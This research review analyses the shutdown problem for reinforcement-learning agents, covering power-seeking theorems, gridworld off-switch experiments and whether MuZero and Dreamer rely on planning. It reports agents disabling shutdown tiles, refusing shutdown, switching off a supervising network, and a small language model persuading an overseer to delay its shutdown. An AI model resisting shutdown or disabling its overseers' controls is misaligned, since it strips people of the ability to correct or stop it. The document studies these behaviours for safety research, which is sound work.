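The two results are compatible. In the robot's case, the off state ranks above the dock in half of the six orders and above the floor in half, which is Gallow's even split, but it ranks above both in only a third. Staying on has an advantage when it leads to several outcomes and the agent can later choose the best. Gallow's assumption of independence is harder to accept, since an agent will usually value similar outcomes similarly.

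For MuZero and Dreamer, the value after termination is always 0, so we can't assign a large continuing reward to the off state as Turner and colleagues do. Another form of the argument still works. Suppose an agent can choose among ten futures, each with an independent, even chance of a positive or negative return. The chance that all ten returns are negative is 1 in 1,024, and otherwise the agent does better by staying on. With a single future, staying on is better half the time, as in Gallow's result.

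Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges counting states altogether. Suppose a designer replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions will favour going there. Either this trick solves the shutdown problem, or a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like a single off state, in which case the number of states was never good evidence about its behaviour.

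Thorstad's second alternative fits world-model agents well. If every state in Dreamland gives zero reward, an agent that correctly predicts this will value the whole network at 0, however large it is. But the agent will still avoid Dreamland if it expects a positive return elsewhere. So Thorstad's objection weakens the inference from counting, but an agent can still have a reason to avoid shutdown because it would lose reward.

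### Trained agents in new situations

An agent may learn to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Its behaviour in training had been equally consistent with the goal of getting the coin and the goal of finishing the level.

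Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions that would justify the agent's behaviour in training. They assume that the agent learns one of these with equal probability. The agent then reaches a new situation where one action shuts it down and every other action leads to states it never visited in training. They also assume that rewards are never negative and that the discount factor is close enough to 1 that the agent gives weight to returning to a state.

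The proof again swaps rewards. Suppose that in this new situation the off state has a reward of 10, which the agent gets only once. Another state has a reward of 1, and the agent can visit it on every second step. With γ at 0.9, those visits count as

1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.3

so shutdown is worth 10 and staying on is worth 5.3, leaving out a factor of γ that both share. After the swap, shutdown is worth 1 and staying on is worth 53. Neither state occurred in training, so both reward functions fit the agent's past behaviour and are equally likely. If the agent could return to any of n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has at least n counterparts that oppose it. The chance that the agent avoids shutdown is then at least n/(n + 1), or 90% for nine states.

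In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad rejects the assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake could steal it, kill it or frighten children with it, but these extra options hardly make the person less likely to walk away, because they have learned from other situations what to do. Thorstad argues that trained systems generalise similarly, so an agent that has learned to respect shutdown requests will probably respect new ones. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the simplifications they would like later work to relax.

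The objection is strong for MuZero and Dreamer. Their reward predictors are close to a learned reward function, but their predictions for a new state depend on the states the agent has trained on, so they are not random. If the robot has learned that red panels cut its power, it may predict that a red button will too. If nothing stopped it during training, the model may well predict that the robot's rewards will continue after someone presses the button. Planning then gives the robot no reason to resist, however many compatible goals there are.

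Gunter and colleagues examine what happens when the environment differs slightly from training. They prove that if every policy close enough to the best one shuts down within N steps on average, then policies twice as close to the best will shut down within N + 1 steps in a sufficiently similar environment. Adding a single state that resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave can undo this guarantee, however close the resemblance, because the agent can "play dead" by entering that state.

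### Preferences about a shutdown button

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) starts from preferences instead of rewards. Thorstad restates one of its theorems with an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent someone from pressing it, or press it.

Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself, and that these actions lead to shutdown with probabilities of 20%, 5% and 90% respectively. The agent predicts what will happen if the button is pressed and what will happen if it isn't, so each action is a gamble between the same two results with different odds. If the agent prefers the unpressed result, it tries to prevent the press, because that makes the result most likely. If it prefers the pressed result, it presses the button. Only an agent with no preference between the results has no reason to do either.

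The theorem needs six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between results it ranks equally.
- It plans by first predicting its own later choices.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button as such.

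An agent that correctly maximises expected return automatically meets the first five conditions, because it compares options by a single number and works backwards from later values. Whether it meets the sixth depends on the reward. A designer can make the agent violate it by adding a penalty for tampering, such as the -2 for disabling the robot's switch. Thornley's theorems suggest that agents will often manipulate the button even when they have to give something up to do so.

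An earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem* adds that more patient agents will make greater sacrifices. To remove a single 20% risk of being stopped, for example, the robot would sacrifice up to 1.8 units of reward at γ = 0.9, about 20 at 0.99 and about 66 at 0.997. A penalty that deters one agent may therefore have no effect on a more patient one.

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to shut down. A dog may want to eat something it found on the street and still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent could generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. The request is evidence that carrying on may do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may also value compliance for its own sake.

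Thorstad's response is a good reason not to apply the theorem to every AI system, but it is weak for a robot with a fixed reward for sorting parcels. A request to stop doesn't change what the robot knows about how much a parcel is worth. The robot does predict a higher chance that somebody will press the switch, so it has more reason to disable it. The response works only if human wishes affect the reward, or if the agent is uncertain about the reward and treats the request as information about it.

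### When resources run out

An agent's own losses can also end its run. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents with a budget that rises and falls with their rewards. The agent stops when its budget reaches zero. It can't lose more than it has, so with a budget of 10, a loss of 100 counts as a loss of 10.

They illustrate this with an assistant whose user will end the conversation if their accumulated satisfaction runs out. The assistant can choose among three kinds of answer:

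| Answer | Possible results | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always +1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of -20 | 7 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of -100 | 4.5 |

The moderate answer is best on average. But if the budget is 10 and only one round remains, the assistant can lose no more than 10. The moderate answer is then worth 8 to the assistant and the extremely detailed one 9, so the assistant chooses the extremely detailed one, despite a small chance of a disaster in which the user would bear the full loss.

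With many rounds left, the same assistant becomes cautious and asks for more detail, because that is the only choice that can't end the conversation. If the value of continuing is roughly the same after every answer that doesn't end the conversation, asking becomes the best choice once that value exceeds 160, which takes about 23 more rounds at 7 points a round.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of both effects. An agent chooses the safest action when that action's survival advantage, multiplied by the value of the future, exceeds the reward the agent gives up by choosing it. A long horizon makes this likely because the future is worth more. Near the end, an agent with a small budget ignores how bad its losses could be, and one with a large enough budget takes the action with the highest average reward.

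Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume a single resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent. Their agents have no preference for safety or danger built into their rewards, so their caution and recklessness both come from planning around termination. An experiment that places the off-switch near the end of an episode could therefore miss avoidance that would appear earlier. Heavier penalties may not help, because once a loss is large enough to end the run, increasing it makes no difference to the agent.

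### Which assumptions MuZero and Dreamer meet

Programmers build these agents in ways that satisfy some of the theorems' assumptions. MuZero and Dreamer train to maximise expected discounted return over many episodes, and they lose reward when shut down if the program records the shutdown as a termination. Orseau and Armstrong's theory of safe interruptibility avoids this loss by treating interruptions as the agent's own choices rather than part of the environment.

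An experimenter also knows the reward, so they do not need to ask what most reward functions favour. In a small environment, they can calculate the best policy and check whether it disables the switch. The counting theorems are more useful for judging whether the result would be specific to that reward.

Whether a trained agent comes close to the best policy has to be tested. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, even when they outperform people, and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe everything relevant. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies don't generally optimise reward. This later argument applies more to Dreamer, which acts from a trained policy, than to MuZero, which searches before every move.

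The theorem about an agent that avoids certain death also assumes that the agent knows its environment. MuZero and Dreamer have to learn theirs, so experiments also need to test whether their models predict the switch correctly and whether MuZero's search ever explores disabling it.

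## Off-switch experiments on agents without world models

The theorems describe ideal agents. Researchers have also trained real agents in small environments with an off-switch. Most of these agents were model-free, so their results serve as a baseline for judging the effect of planning.

### The button in the warehouse

The off-switch environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* is a warehouse laid out as a grid. The agent moves one cell at a time towards a goal, which gives 50 points and ends the episode. The agent loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The route passes through a narrow corridor where, in the designers' story, the agent often has to stop to avoid hitting a worker. This corridor contains the tile mentioned earlier, which has a 50% chance of holding the agent. An agent held there keeps losing 1 point per step until the episode reaches its step limit. A button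 elsewhere in the warehouse disables the tile, but reaching it makes the journey longer.

The designers wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions, so they added a second score, hidden from the agent, that counts the reward only from episodes without an interruption. Pressing the button lowers this score by 4 because it makes the route longer.

The designers trained two model-free agents. A2C consists of a policy and a critic that learn together from the agent's latest steps. Rainbow is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. Each agent trained for a million steps, or at least 10,000 episodes, which was enough to encounter the interruption thousands of times. The designers repeated the training with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C tended to be unstable. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored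 it and walked straight over the tile.

A2C had no human text or demonstrations to copy, so this was self-preservation without imitation. It had no world model to plan with either.

### What a perfect planner would do

Suppose the direct route takes eight moves and the route by the button takes twelve. The direct route then earns 50 − 8 = 42 if nothing stops the agent and −100 if the tile does. At a 50% risk, the average is

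0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29

The button route earns 50 − 12 = 38 every time, so a perfect planner presses the button and gains 67 points on average.

If p is the risk of interruption, the direct route is worth 42 − 142p, which falls below 38 once p exceeds 4/142, or about 2.8%. The exact lengths of the routes hardly matter, since making both four moves longer would raise the threshold only to 2.9%. Discounting raises the threshold to about 5% at γ = 0.99, which both agents used, and to about 3.5% at γ = 0.997, but the tile's actual risk is far above either figure.

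Most of the loss comes from the penalty the agent keeps receiving while it is stuck. If an interruption at the tile, four moves from the start, ended the episode, an interrupted run would score −4 instead of −100, and the threshold would be 4/46, or 8.7%. At a 50% risk, the direct route would average 19, so pressing the button would still be much better.

Judged by its reward, then, Rainbow made an expensive mistake, though it was the behaviour the designers wanted.

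### Why only A2C pressed the button

Orseau and Armstrong's theory of safe interruptibility predicted that the interruptions would not affect the behaviour Rainbow learned. The theory distinguishes between on-policy and off-policy learning algorithms. An on-policy algorithm, such as A2C, learns how much reward the agent's actual behaviour brings, including any behaviour that an outsider forces on the agent. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn the value of the best behaviour from data in which the agent behaved differently.

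If the tile is four moves from the goal and rewards are not discounted, an uninterrupted run from the tile earns 46 and an interrupted one loses 96, which averages −25. A2C's critic learns from what actually happened, so its value for the tile will move towards −25. A2C's policy will then start to favour pressing the button first.

Rainbow learned from a different record of the same events. When the interruption mechanism took over, it replaced the agent's choice of "left" with "up", which kept the agent in place. The designers had Rainbow learn from the action actually taken, so every "left" in its records came from a run in which the agent got through, and was worth 46. "Up" was worth 45, because Q-learning calculated its value as if the agent had wasted one step and could still go left. Q-learning values a state by its best action, so the tile was worth 46 and the direct route 42, compared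 with 38 for the button.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* stresses that the result depended on this record and that producing it took a small change to the program. If Rainbow had learned from the intended action, its records would have contained many failed attempts to go left, and the tile's value would have dropped.

The designers also had Rainbow update on one step at a time. The usual version adds up several real rewards before relying on an estimate, so its calculation includes some of the reward lost during an interruption. They saw the effect in another environment of the collection, where the agent can drink whisky on its way to gold. The whisky is worth 5 but makes 90% of the agent's later moves random, which overrides its choices much as an interruption does. Rainbow drank the whisky when it used one-step Q-learning, but it quickly learned to avoid it with three-step updates or with Sarsa,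 an on-policy update rule. This comparison isolates the effect of the update rule better than the one between A2C and Rainbow, which differ in many other ways.

Three-step updates probably would not have changed Rainbow's behaviour in the warehouse. An interrupted run would add two wasted steps to the total for stepping onto the tile. Interruptions happen half the time, so the value of that move would fall by about 1, which is less than the 4 lost by pressing the button.

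The theory is also limited to environments whose states leave out the agent itself and the shutdown signals, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) points out. Suppose a lamp lit up whenever the tile held the agent. The only action recorded while the lamp was lit would be "up", so Rainbow would have no evidence that "left" still leads out. It could learn a low value for the states with the lamp lit, which would give it a reason to avoid the tile.

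### What a world model would learn from the same runs

Neither A2C nor Rainbow had a world model, so we can only infer from how MuZero and Dreamer learn what they would do in the warehouse.

If the program records intended actions, a world model learns that "left" sometimes fails on the tile. The model needs memory to predict these failures accurately, because an agent that has just arrived has an even chance of leaving, while one that has already failed to leave has no chance. Dreamer's recurrent state and MuZero's record of recent images and actions can supply this memory. A model without memory would average over all attempts. An interrupted run contains 96 failures and an uninterrupted run contains one success, so the model would estimate that "left" works about once in 97 attempts. With or without memory, the model predicts a large loss from entering the tile, so planning favours pressing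 the button.

If the program records executed actions, the same runs teach the model that "left" always works and "up" never does. The model doesn't predict the actions an outsider will impose. A search from the start would find a value of 42 for the direct route and 38 for the button, so the agent would take the direct route. It would look indifferent to interruption only because it had failed to predict it.

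The loss can still affect planning through the value estimates. In an interrupted run, the ten real rewards in MuZero's Atari target are each −1, so even if the estimate that follows is an optimistic 46, the target for the tile is only 36, compared with 46 in an uninterrupted run. The learned value of arriving at the tile would therefore be about 41, which makes the direct route worth 37, just less than the button's 38. But a search that continued past the tile would predict that "left" succeeds and move the direct route's estimate back towards 42. MuZero's choice could then depend on how far its search reached. Dreamer's imagined runs would contain no interruptions, but its critic also learns from stored experience, which includes the real losses.

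An experimenter who wants to test for planning should record the agent's intended actions. Many programs probably do this already, since Rainbow's had to be changed to do otherwise.

Ending the episode avoids the problem because the last recorded action is then the step onto the tile, which the agent chose itself. Both a world model and Rainbow can learn that this step ends the episode half the time. Rainbow would then value the direct route at 19 and head for the button instead. Its indifference depends on the interruption replacing its actions, so that indifference should not carry over to a true termination.

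### Postponing a scheduled shutdown

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) placed agents in grids of at most five cells by five, containing coins of different values and a button that postpones shutdown. Shutdown otherwise comes after a fixed number of steps, and the agent's input includes the countdown. In one grid the agent has two steps, enough to reach a coin worth 2. Pressing the button adds a third step, enough to reach a coin worth 4 instead. With a discount factor of 0.99, the plan without the button is worth 1.98 and the plan with it is worth 3.92.

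Cullen and colleagues mainly studied a training method that makes agents indifferent to the length of their runs, but the ordinary agents they trained for comparison are more useful here. These agents were rewarded only for the value of the coins they collected, not for surviving. The researchers trained five of them with A2C and five with PPO, another model-free method with a policy and a critic. Training lasted 100 million steps on 976 grids, and the agents were then tested on 200 grids with new layouts.

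Cullen and colleagues measured how evenly an agent divides its choices between the available run lengths. An agent that picks each of two lengths half the time scores 1, and one that always picks the same length scores 0. The ordinary agents scored 0.000 in training and in the test. An agent would get that score by always pressing the button or by never pressing it, and the paper doesn't report how often the ordinary agents pressed it overall. It does show the policy of a typical PPO agent on one of the test grids, where the agent pressed the button with a probability very close to 1 and then usually collected the coin worth 4.

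The agent had never seen that grid, so a model-free agent can learn to postpone shutdown and do so in a new layout, provided it has practised with similar buttons elsewhere. This makes moving the switch a weaker test of planning than disconnecting the parcel robot's panel. Once the panel was disconnected, an agent following past practice would take a different route from one acting on a correct prediction.

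The new training method shows where the ordinary agents' preference came from. It divides the value of the coins by the most the agent could have collected in a run of the chosen length, so the best short run and the best long run both start at 1. It then multiplies the result by

0.9^(a − (i − 1)/k)

where a is how often the agent has already chosen that length on this grid, i is the number of the current attempt and k is the number of lengths available. Suppose an agent has two lengths to choose from and took the long run on its first two attempts. On the third, another long run earns at most 0.9 and a short one 1.11. The agent can't see its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing at random.

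Agents trained in this way scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C on the test grids. They also collected 74% of the coin value available for their chosen run length, compared with 67% for ordinary PPO agents and 64% for ordinary A2C agents. For A2C, the researchers changed only the reward between the two kinds of training, so the ordinary agents' fixed choice of run length came from their reward and not from a built-in bias in the algorithm toward longer or shorter runs.

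Cullen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. The model chose the button in all 1,000 test questions when trained with the ordinary reward, and in 436 when trained with the new one. In another 100 questions, it could influence a human overseer to delay its shutdown. It did so 91% of the time with the ordinary reward and 47% with the new one. In the example they give, influencing the overseer was worth 24.5 coins on average and leaving the decision alone was worth 23.5, but the text of the first option also included the words "maximise expected value", a cue that a language model may simply follow.

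### Refusing to shut down

Hudson adapted the warehouse to compare two ways of avoiding shutdown. The agent has to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down and a button that disables the tile. One tile represents the official shutdown channel, and the agent can refuse its requests without penalty, but it can't refuse the other tile's. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 32, and the discount factor γ is 0.95.

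Hudson trained the standard agent, a model-free actor-critic like A2C, with 64 random seeds. It refused the official shutdown in 78% of runs when both tiles were active and in 86% when only the official one was active. With both active, it also reached the goal in 88% of runs, so it must have disabled the other tile in most of them.

These figures are weak evidence about the effect of reward, because the agents learned from demonstrations first. Hudson trained them on 512 episodes that showed the best routes to the goal, some of which went via the buttons. The demonstrations showed the agent refusing shutdown every time. The agents then learned from reward for 1,024 episodes. Their refusals could therefore be self-preservation imitated from the demonstrations, although the demonstrator was a program, not a person.

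Results from another group of agents make imitation the more likely explanation. These agents received a reward of 128 for accepting an official shutdown, four times the value of the goal, so an agent that maximised its reward would have accepted. They still refused in 75% of runs with both tiles active and in 83% with only the official tile active. After the demonstrations, they probably accepted too rarely to learn how large the reward was.

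Reward had a clearer effect on agents that Hudson prevented from refusing. Many of them learned to avoid shutdown by disabling the tile instead, even though this took longer. A 90% risk of shutdown leaves a tenth of the goal's expected value, so at γ = 0.95 disabling the tile is worth a detour of up to 44 extra moves. These agents pressed a button labelled D, evidently the one for the official tile, in 63% of runs with both tiles active and in 80% with only that tile active, compared with 11% and 0% for the standard agents. Both groups had seen demonstrations of the buttons, so copying alone doesn't explain the difference.

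Hudson's second experiment included no demonstrations of refusal. An agent collects ripe or unripe fruit at 1 point each. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, there is a 90% chance of a signal that would replace its policy with one that collects only ripe fruit. The signal doesn't shut the agent down, but accepting it reduces the agent's reward in a similar way. The first stage of training contained no such signals and reinforced accepting and refusing equally. The standard agents nevertheless learned to refuse about 95% of the time. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid picking unripe fruit under supervision. In the environment where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 pieces of it in 32 moves, compared with 7.8 for the standard agents. They also collected fewer pieces of ripe fruit, 5.4 compared with 8.1. A large reward for accepting the signal worked in this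 experiment, unlike in the first, and agents trained with it never refused in that environment. This fits the view that the demonstrations caused the failure in the first experiment.

Under Hudson's proposed remedy, the corrigibility transformation, the agent still predicts the loss, but the prediction no longer affects its choice. The agent earns its reward as soon as it chooses an action, and later rewards don't count. The reward is the return the critic predicts if the agent refuses shutdown, plus a bonus if it accepts. In the warehouse, the bonus was 8. Suppose the critic predicts that, if the agent refuses shutdown, the direct route will return 20 and going by the button will return 15. Taking the direct route and accepting shutdown then earns 28, compared with 20 for taking it and refusing, or 23 for pressing the button and accepting. The trained agents accepted shutdown in 89% and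 92% of runs, about as often as the tile issued a shutdown request.

### Disabling a supervisor

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, November 2026) described an experiment in which the off-switch belongs to the supervisor. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had suggested giving AI systems something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. Balogh reverses the roles and has a "mother" network train a "child" network to look after people.

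The people in this small world become thirsty, and the child has two steps to bring them water. Serving a request earns a reward of 3. The child can also work on its own task, for a reward that Balogh varies. If it proposes to let a request expire, the mother ends its run, and it receives no further reward. The child can avoid this by serving every request in time, or it can spend one step switching the mother off and then work on its own task forever.

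Balogh derives that, with γ at 0.95 and a 50% chance of a new request at each step, switching the mother off is better if serving a request earns less than about 0.82 times as much as a step of the child's own task. Suppose a request has one step left and serving it earns 3. If the child's own task also earns 3 per step, serving the request and leaving the mother on is worth 60, and switching the mother off is worth 57. If the task earns 6 per step, the figures are about 104 and 114, so switching off is better.

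The simulation results were consistent with this. When the reward for its own task was 6, the child frequently switched the mother off with all five random seeds, though Balogh doesn't give a rate. In another version, the mother corrected mistakes without ending the run, and the probability that the child switched her off rounded to zero. Balogh attributes this to the mother doing the child's work for it. The child has no reason to disable the mother if her interventions don't reduce its reward.

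This experiment differs from the others in its learning method. Balogh's policy trials, presumably including this one, used the exact probability of every event to calculate how each change to the policy would affect the expected return, rather than estimating returns from experience. The child was therefore not model-free, but it hadn't learned a world model either. Its training resembled Dreamer's, except that the programmer supplied a perfect model. In a world small enough to solve by hand, predicted losses were enough to train a policy that disables the child's supervisor.

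## Whether planning drives what trained agents do

Balogh's "child" network acted from a trained policy, although a model of its world had shaped that policy. A trained MuZero, whose policy has learned from many earlier searches, may likewise rely mostly on that policy rather than on new searches. Several groups have measured how much trained agents still depend on planning, but none of their experiments included an off-switch.

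### Death in survival games

World-model agents do learn to avoid dying in games. Dreamer had to stay alive for a long time to collect diamonds in *Minecraft*. Danijar Hafner, who designed the two-dimensional survival game Crafter, saw agents dig tunnels and build houses in it after training without human play to copy.

The games are still weak evidence about off-switches, partly because they penalise injury directly. Crafter deducts 0.1 for each health point the player loses and gives it back when the player recovers. A player with full health has nine points, so dying from full health deducts 0.9 in total, on top of any future reward the player misses. Each of the game's 22 achievements earns a reward of 1, and only the first time in an episode. Some of them, such as eating and drinking, also help to keep the player alive. So even an agent that never predicted the end of an episode would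 have good reason to stay healthy.

The penalty is smaller in the *Minecraft* task that Hafner and colleagues used. The agent earns 1 for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond and loses 0.01 for each heart of health lost, so losing all ten hearts lowers its reward by 0.1. Even this can outweigh the future reward lost by dying. With γ at 0.997, a reward of 1 that is 766 steps away is worth about 0.1 now. If the diamond is the only item left and is more than 766 steps away, the penalty for injury is a stronger reason to stay alive than the diamond.

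The agent has also died many times before, and removing the health penalty would not solve that problem. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer on *Minecraft* for 100 million steps. At no more than 36,000 steps per episode, that is at least 2,700 episodes, and far more if the player often dies early. The agent has had many chances to learn from real deaths which situations end badly, and to practise getting out of them. An agent facing an off-switch it has rarely or never encountered would not have had this much practice.

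### Removing the search

One way to find out whether a trained agent relies on search is to take the search away. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* reported such an experiment with MuZero in 2020. It covered eight tasks, including Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, two Atari games and three simulated-robot tasks. The researchers varied where MuZero used its full search, and scored each version on a scale from 0% for an untrained policy to 100% for the complete agent:

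| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to train its policy) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To train its policy | 68.5% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

A policy network trained with search kept about 90% of the performance when it acted without search. Agents strongly needed search in the final test only in Go and Acrobot, a task in which they swing up a two-jointed pendulum. Deep search was seldom necessary. Agents that searched just two steps ahead during training still learned reasonable policies for Sokoban and Go. Increasing trained agents' search well beyond the usual amount, to 625 simulations per move, lowered the median score by 4.7 points.

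These scores measure total reward, which can hide a change in a single decision. For the sorting robot, carrying on was worth 79.2 and disabling the switch was worth 97. If the switch appeared in one episode out of ten, a robot that stopped disabling it would lose less than 2% of its average return. An experimenter who removes the search therefore has to record both the agent's score and what it does at the switch.

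If the agent still avoids the switch without search, it doesn't need to plan when it chooses, though its policy may have learned to avoid the switch from earlier searches.

Later work found that whether planning drives behavior depends heavily on the agent and the task. *What model does MuZero learn?* tested MuZero in 2023 on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout, and in all three the agent did substantially better with search than with its policy alone. But MuZero's search also uses its value network, so the benefit may not come from the world model. When the researchers replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model, search still beat the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

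*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents for simulated robots, each run with and without the same search procedure. TD-MPC2 normally searches three steps ahead. MR.Q normally acts without search, and it learns to predict what follows its actions only to improve its internal representation. Search helped TD-MPC2 on 11 of 12 standard control tasks. It made MR.Q worse on the same set, although the two agents had similarly accurate models.

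Their results on five other tasks are more relevant to shutdown. Search lowered TD-MPC2's return by between 351 and 1,963 points in Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d, and raised it by about 6,500 in HalfCheetah. In the first four, an episode ends early if the robot falls or otherwise leaves a healthy range of positions, while HalfCheetah has no such rule. Planning when choosing actions evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will do better at tasks that can end early.

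Chang and colleagues blame overestimated values. The agent collects its experience with search, but its value function trains on the actions the policy network would choose next, so it tends to overestimate the values of actions it has little data on. Search then favours the actions with the most overestimated values. Termination may have made this worse, since the formula for TD-MPC2's search contains no continuation probability. But termination can't be the whole explanation, because search also hurt TD-MPC2 in a task where a simulated dog only has to stand and episodes don't end early.

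The problem can be fixed. Chang and colleagues gave MR.Q ten value functions, used the lowest of their estimates, and gave the prediction of episode endings ten times its usual weight in training. With these and a few smaller changes, the agent with search scored 1.54 on a normalised scale across the five tasks above, slightly better than the original's 1.46 without search. On humanoid tasks that also involved hands, its score rose from 0.31 to 0.58.

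More computation can also help when the agent is choosing an action. In *AMBI*, Gao, Parr and Konidaris (2026) built an agent that makes temporary copies of its policy and critic before each action and trains them on imagined runs from the current state. For one trained agent on a humanoid walking task, the return rose with more of this training, provided that the critic was updated too. Dreamer also trains on imagined runs, but does so in advance. An agent like AMBI could respond to a new switch before its first move, if its model predicted the switch correctly.

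Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, looked for smaller search budgets that would still let a world-model planner perform its task. The budgets they chose ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the original, depending on the planner and the task. In one task, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, a planner succeeded in 96% of trials whether it compared 9,000 action sequences per decision or 2,400. But it often took different actions with the smaller budget, so two versions of an agent can have the same success rate and still respond differently to an off-switch.

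### Plans inside a policy network

Removing the search doesn't necessarily remove all planning, because a neural network can learn to look ahead without a separate world model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in a model-free agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player has to push four boxes onto four targets. One wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent's recurrent network ran three rounds of internal computation before each move.

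Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity at each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. These did much better than classifiers that saw only the board, and their combined predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent sometimes abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the predicted routes became more accurate.

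To test whether the routes represented in the network affected behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's activity so that it represented the long route instead. Altering the representation of the agent's own path made the agent take the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer altered. Altering the representation of a box's path worked in 56% to 81% of levels. Random changes of a similar size worked in at most about a third.

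This is strong evidence that the agent planned, but it comes mainly from one game and a network whose layout matches the game's grid. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. The plans also have a limited reach. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) found that a recurrent Sokoban network's plan faded after 10 to 15 squares on an enlarged level, so the agent failed. Strengthening the relevant weights let the plan spread further, and the agent solved the level.

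Something similar happens in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose policy network can choose a move without search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, in positions where it found a single best line. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, though it varied greatly between positions. However, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override look-ahead in determining the move.

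This makes a model-free agent a less certain baseline for an off-switch test. If MuZero and a model-free agent both block a new switch, the model-free agent may have learned to plan as well. Changing the network's activity, as Bush and colleagues did, could help show whether it has. If an experimenter can make the agent represent the switch as harmless, and the agent then stops blocking it, its avoidance depended on that representation.

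### Errors on unfamiliar actions

Search should help an agent in unfamiliar situations, as *World Models* suggests, but only if the model predicts those situations well enough. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* tested this in 2020 on a simplified Pac-Man. Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, then played in new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance fell sharply. Searching with the game's real simulator instead helped more, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained on the new mazes.

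*What model does MuZero learn?* gives the best explanation for the learned model's failure. The study took states from trained agents' games, listed every possible sequence of the next four or eight actions, and compared the rewards the model predicted for each sequence with those the game would give. The model's errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the models also evaluated later, better policies of the same agent inaccurately, so an agent may fail to recognise an improvement its search finds.

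The researchers then let MuZero search without guidance from its policy, again using random play to estimate values. This failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked partly, but much less well than the same search using the real game instead of the learned model. The policy normally keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. All three environments were small and deterministic, and the researchers warn against extending the result to agents that train their models differently, such as those that also learn to reconstruct images.

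Pictures of MuZero's predictions support the same conclusion. For *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, researchers trained MuZero on five games with an extra network that turned its hidden states back into images. The images were fairly accurate for situations from late in training, but objects were blurred or missing for situations from the start of training, which the agent no longer met. In the Atari games, the predictions stayed close to the real game for five imagined steps, the number MuZero trains on, and became much worse after that.

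MuZero can tolerate some of these errors because it averages many value estimates. In Go, individual estimates became less accurate further ahead, but their average was more reliable because some were too high and others too low. More search improved play in Go and Gomoku, but play in Breakout and Ms. Pacman got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations.

MuZero can also handle an ending it knows well. In Gomoku, its value estimates remained accurate for about ten imagined steps past the end of the game, but every game it had trained on contained such an ending. An agent would have no such experience with a new off-switch or the action that disables it.

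An agent may have no reason to disable its off switch if its world model underestimates how well that would work. But if the model or value function overrates this unfamiliar action, the search may choose it for that reason. The agent could then disable the switch without having predicted a shutdown, and the result would look like planned self-preservation.

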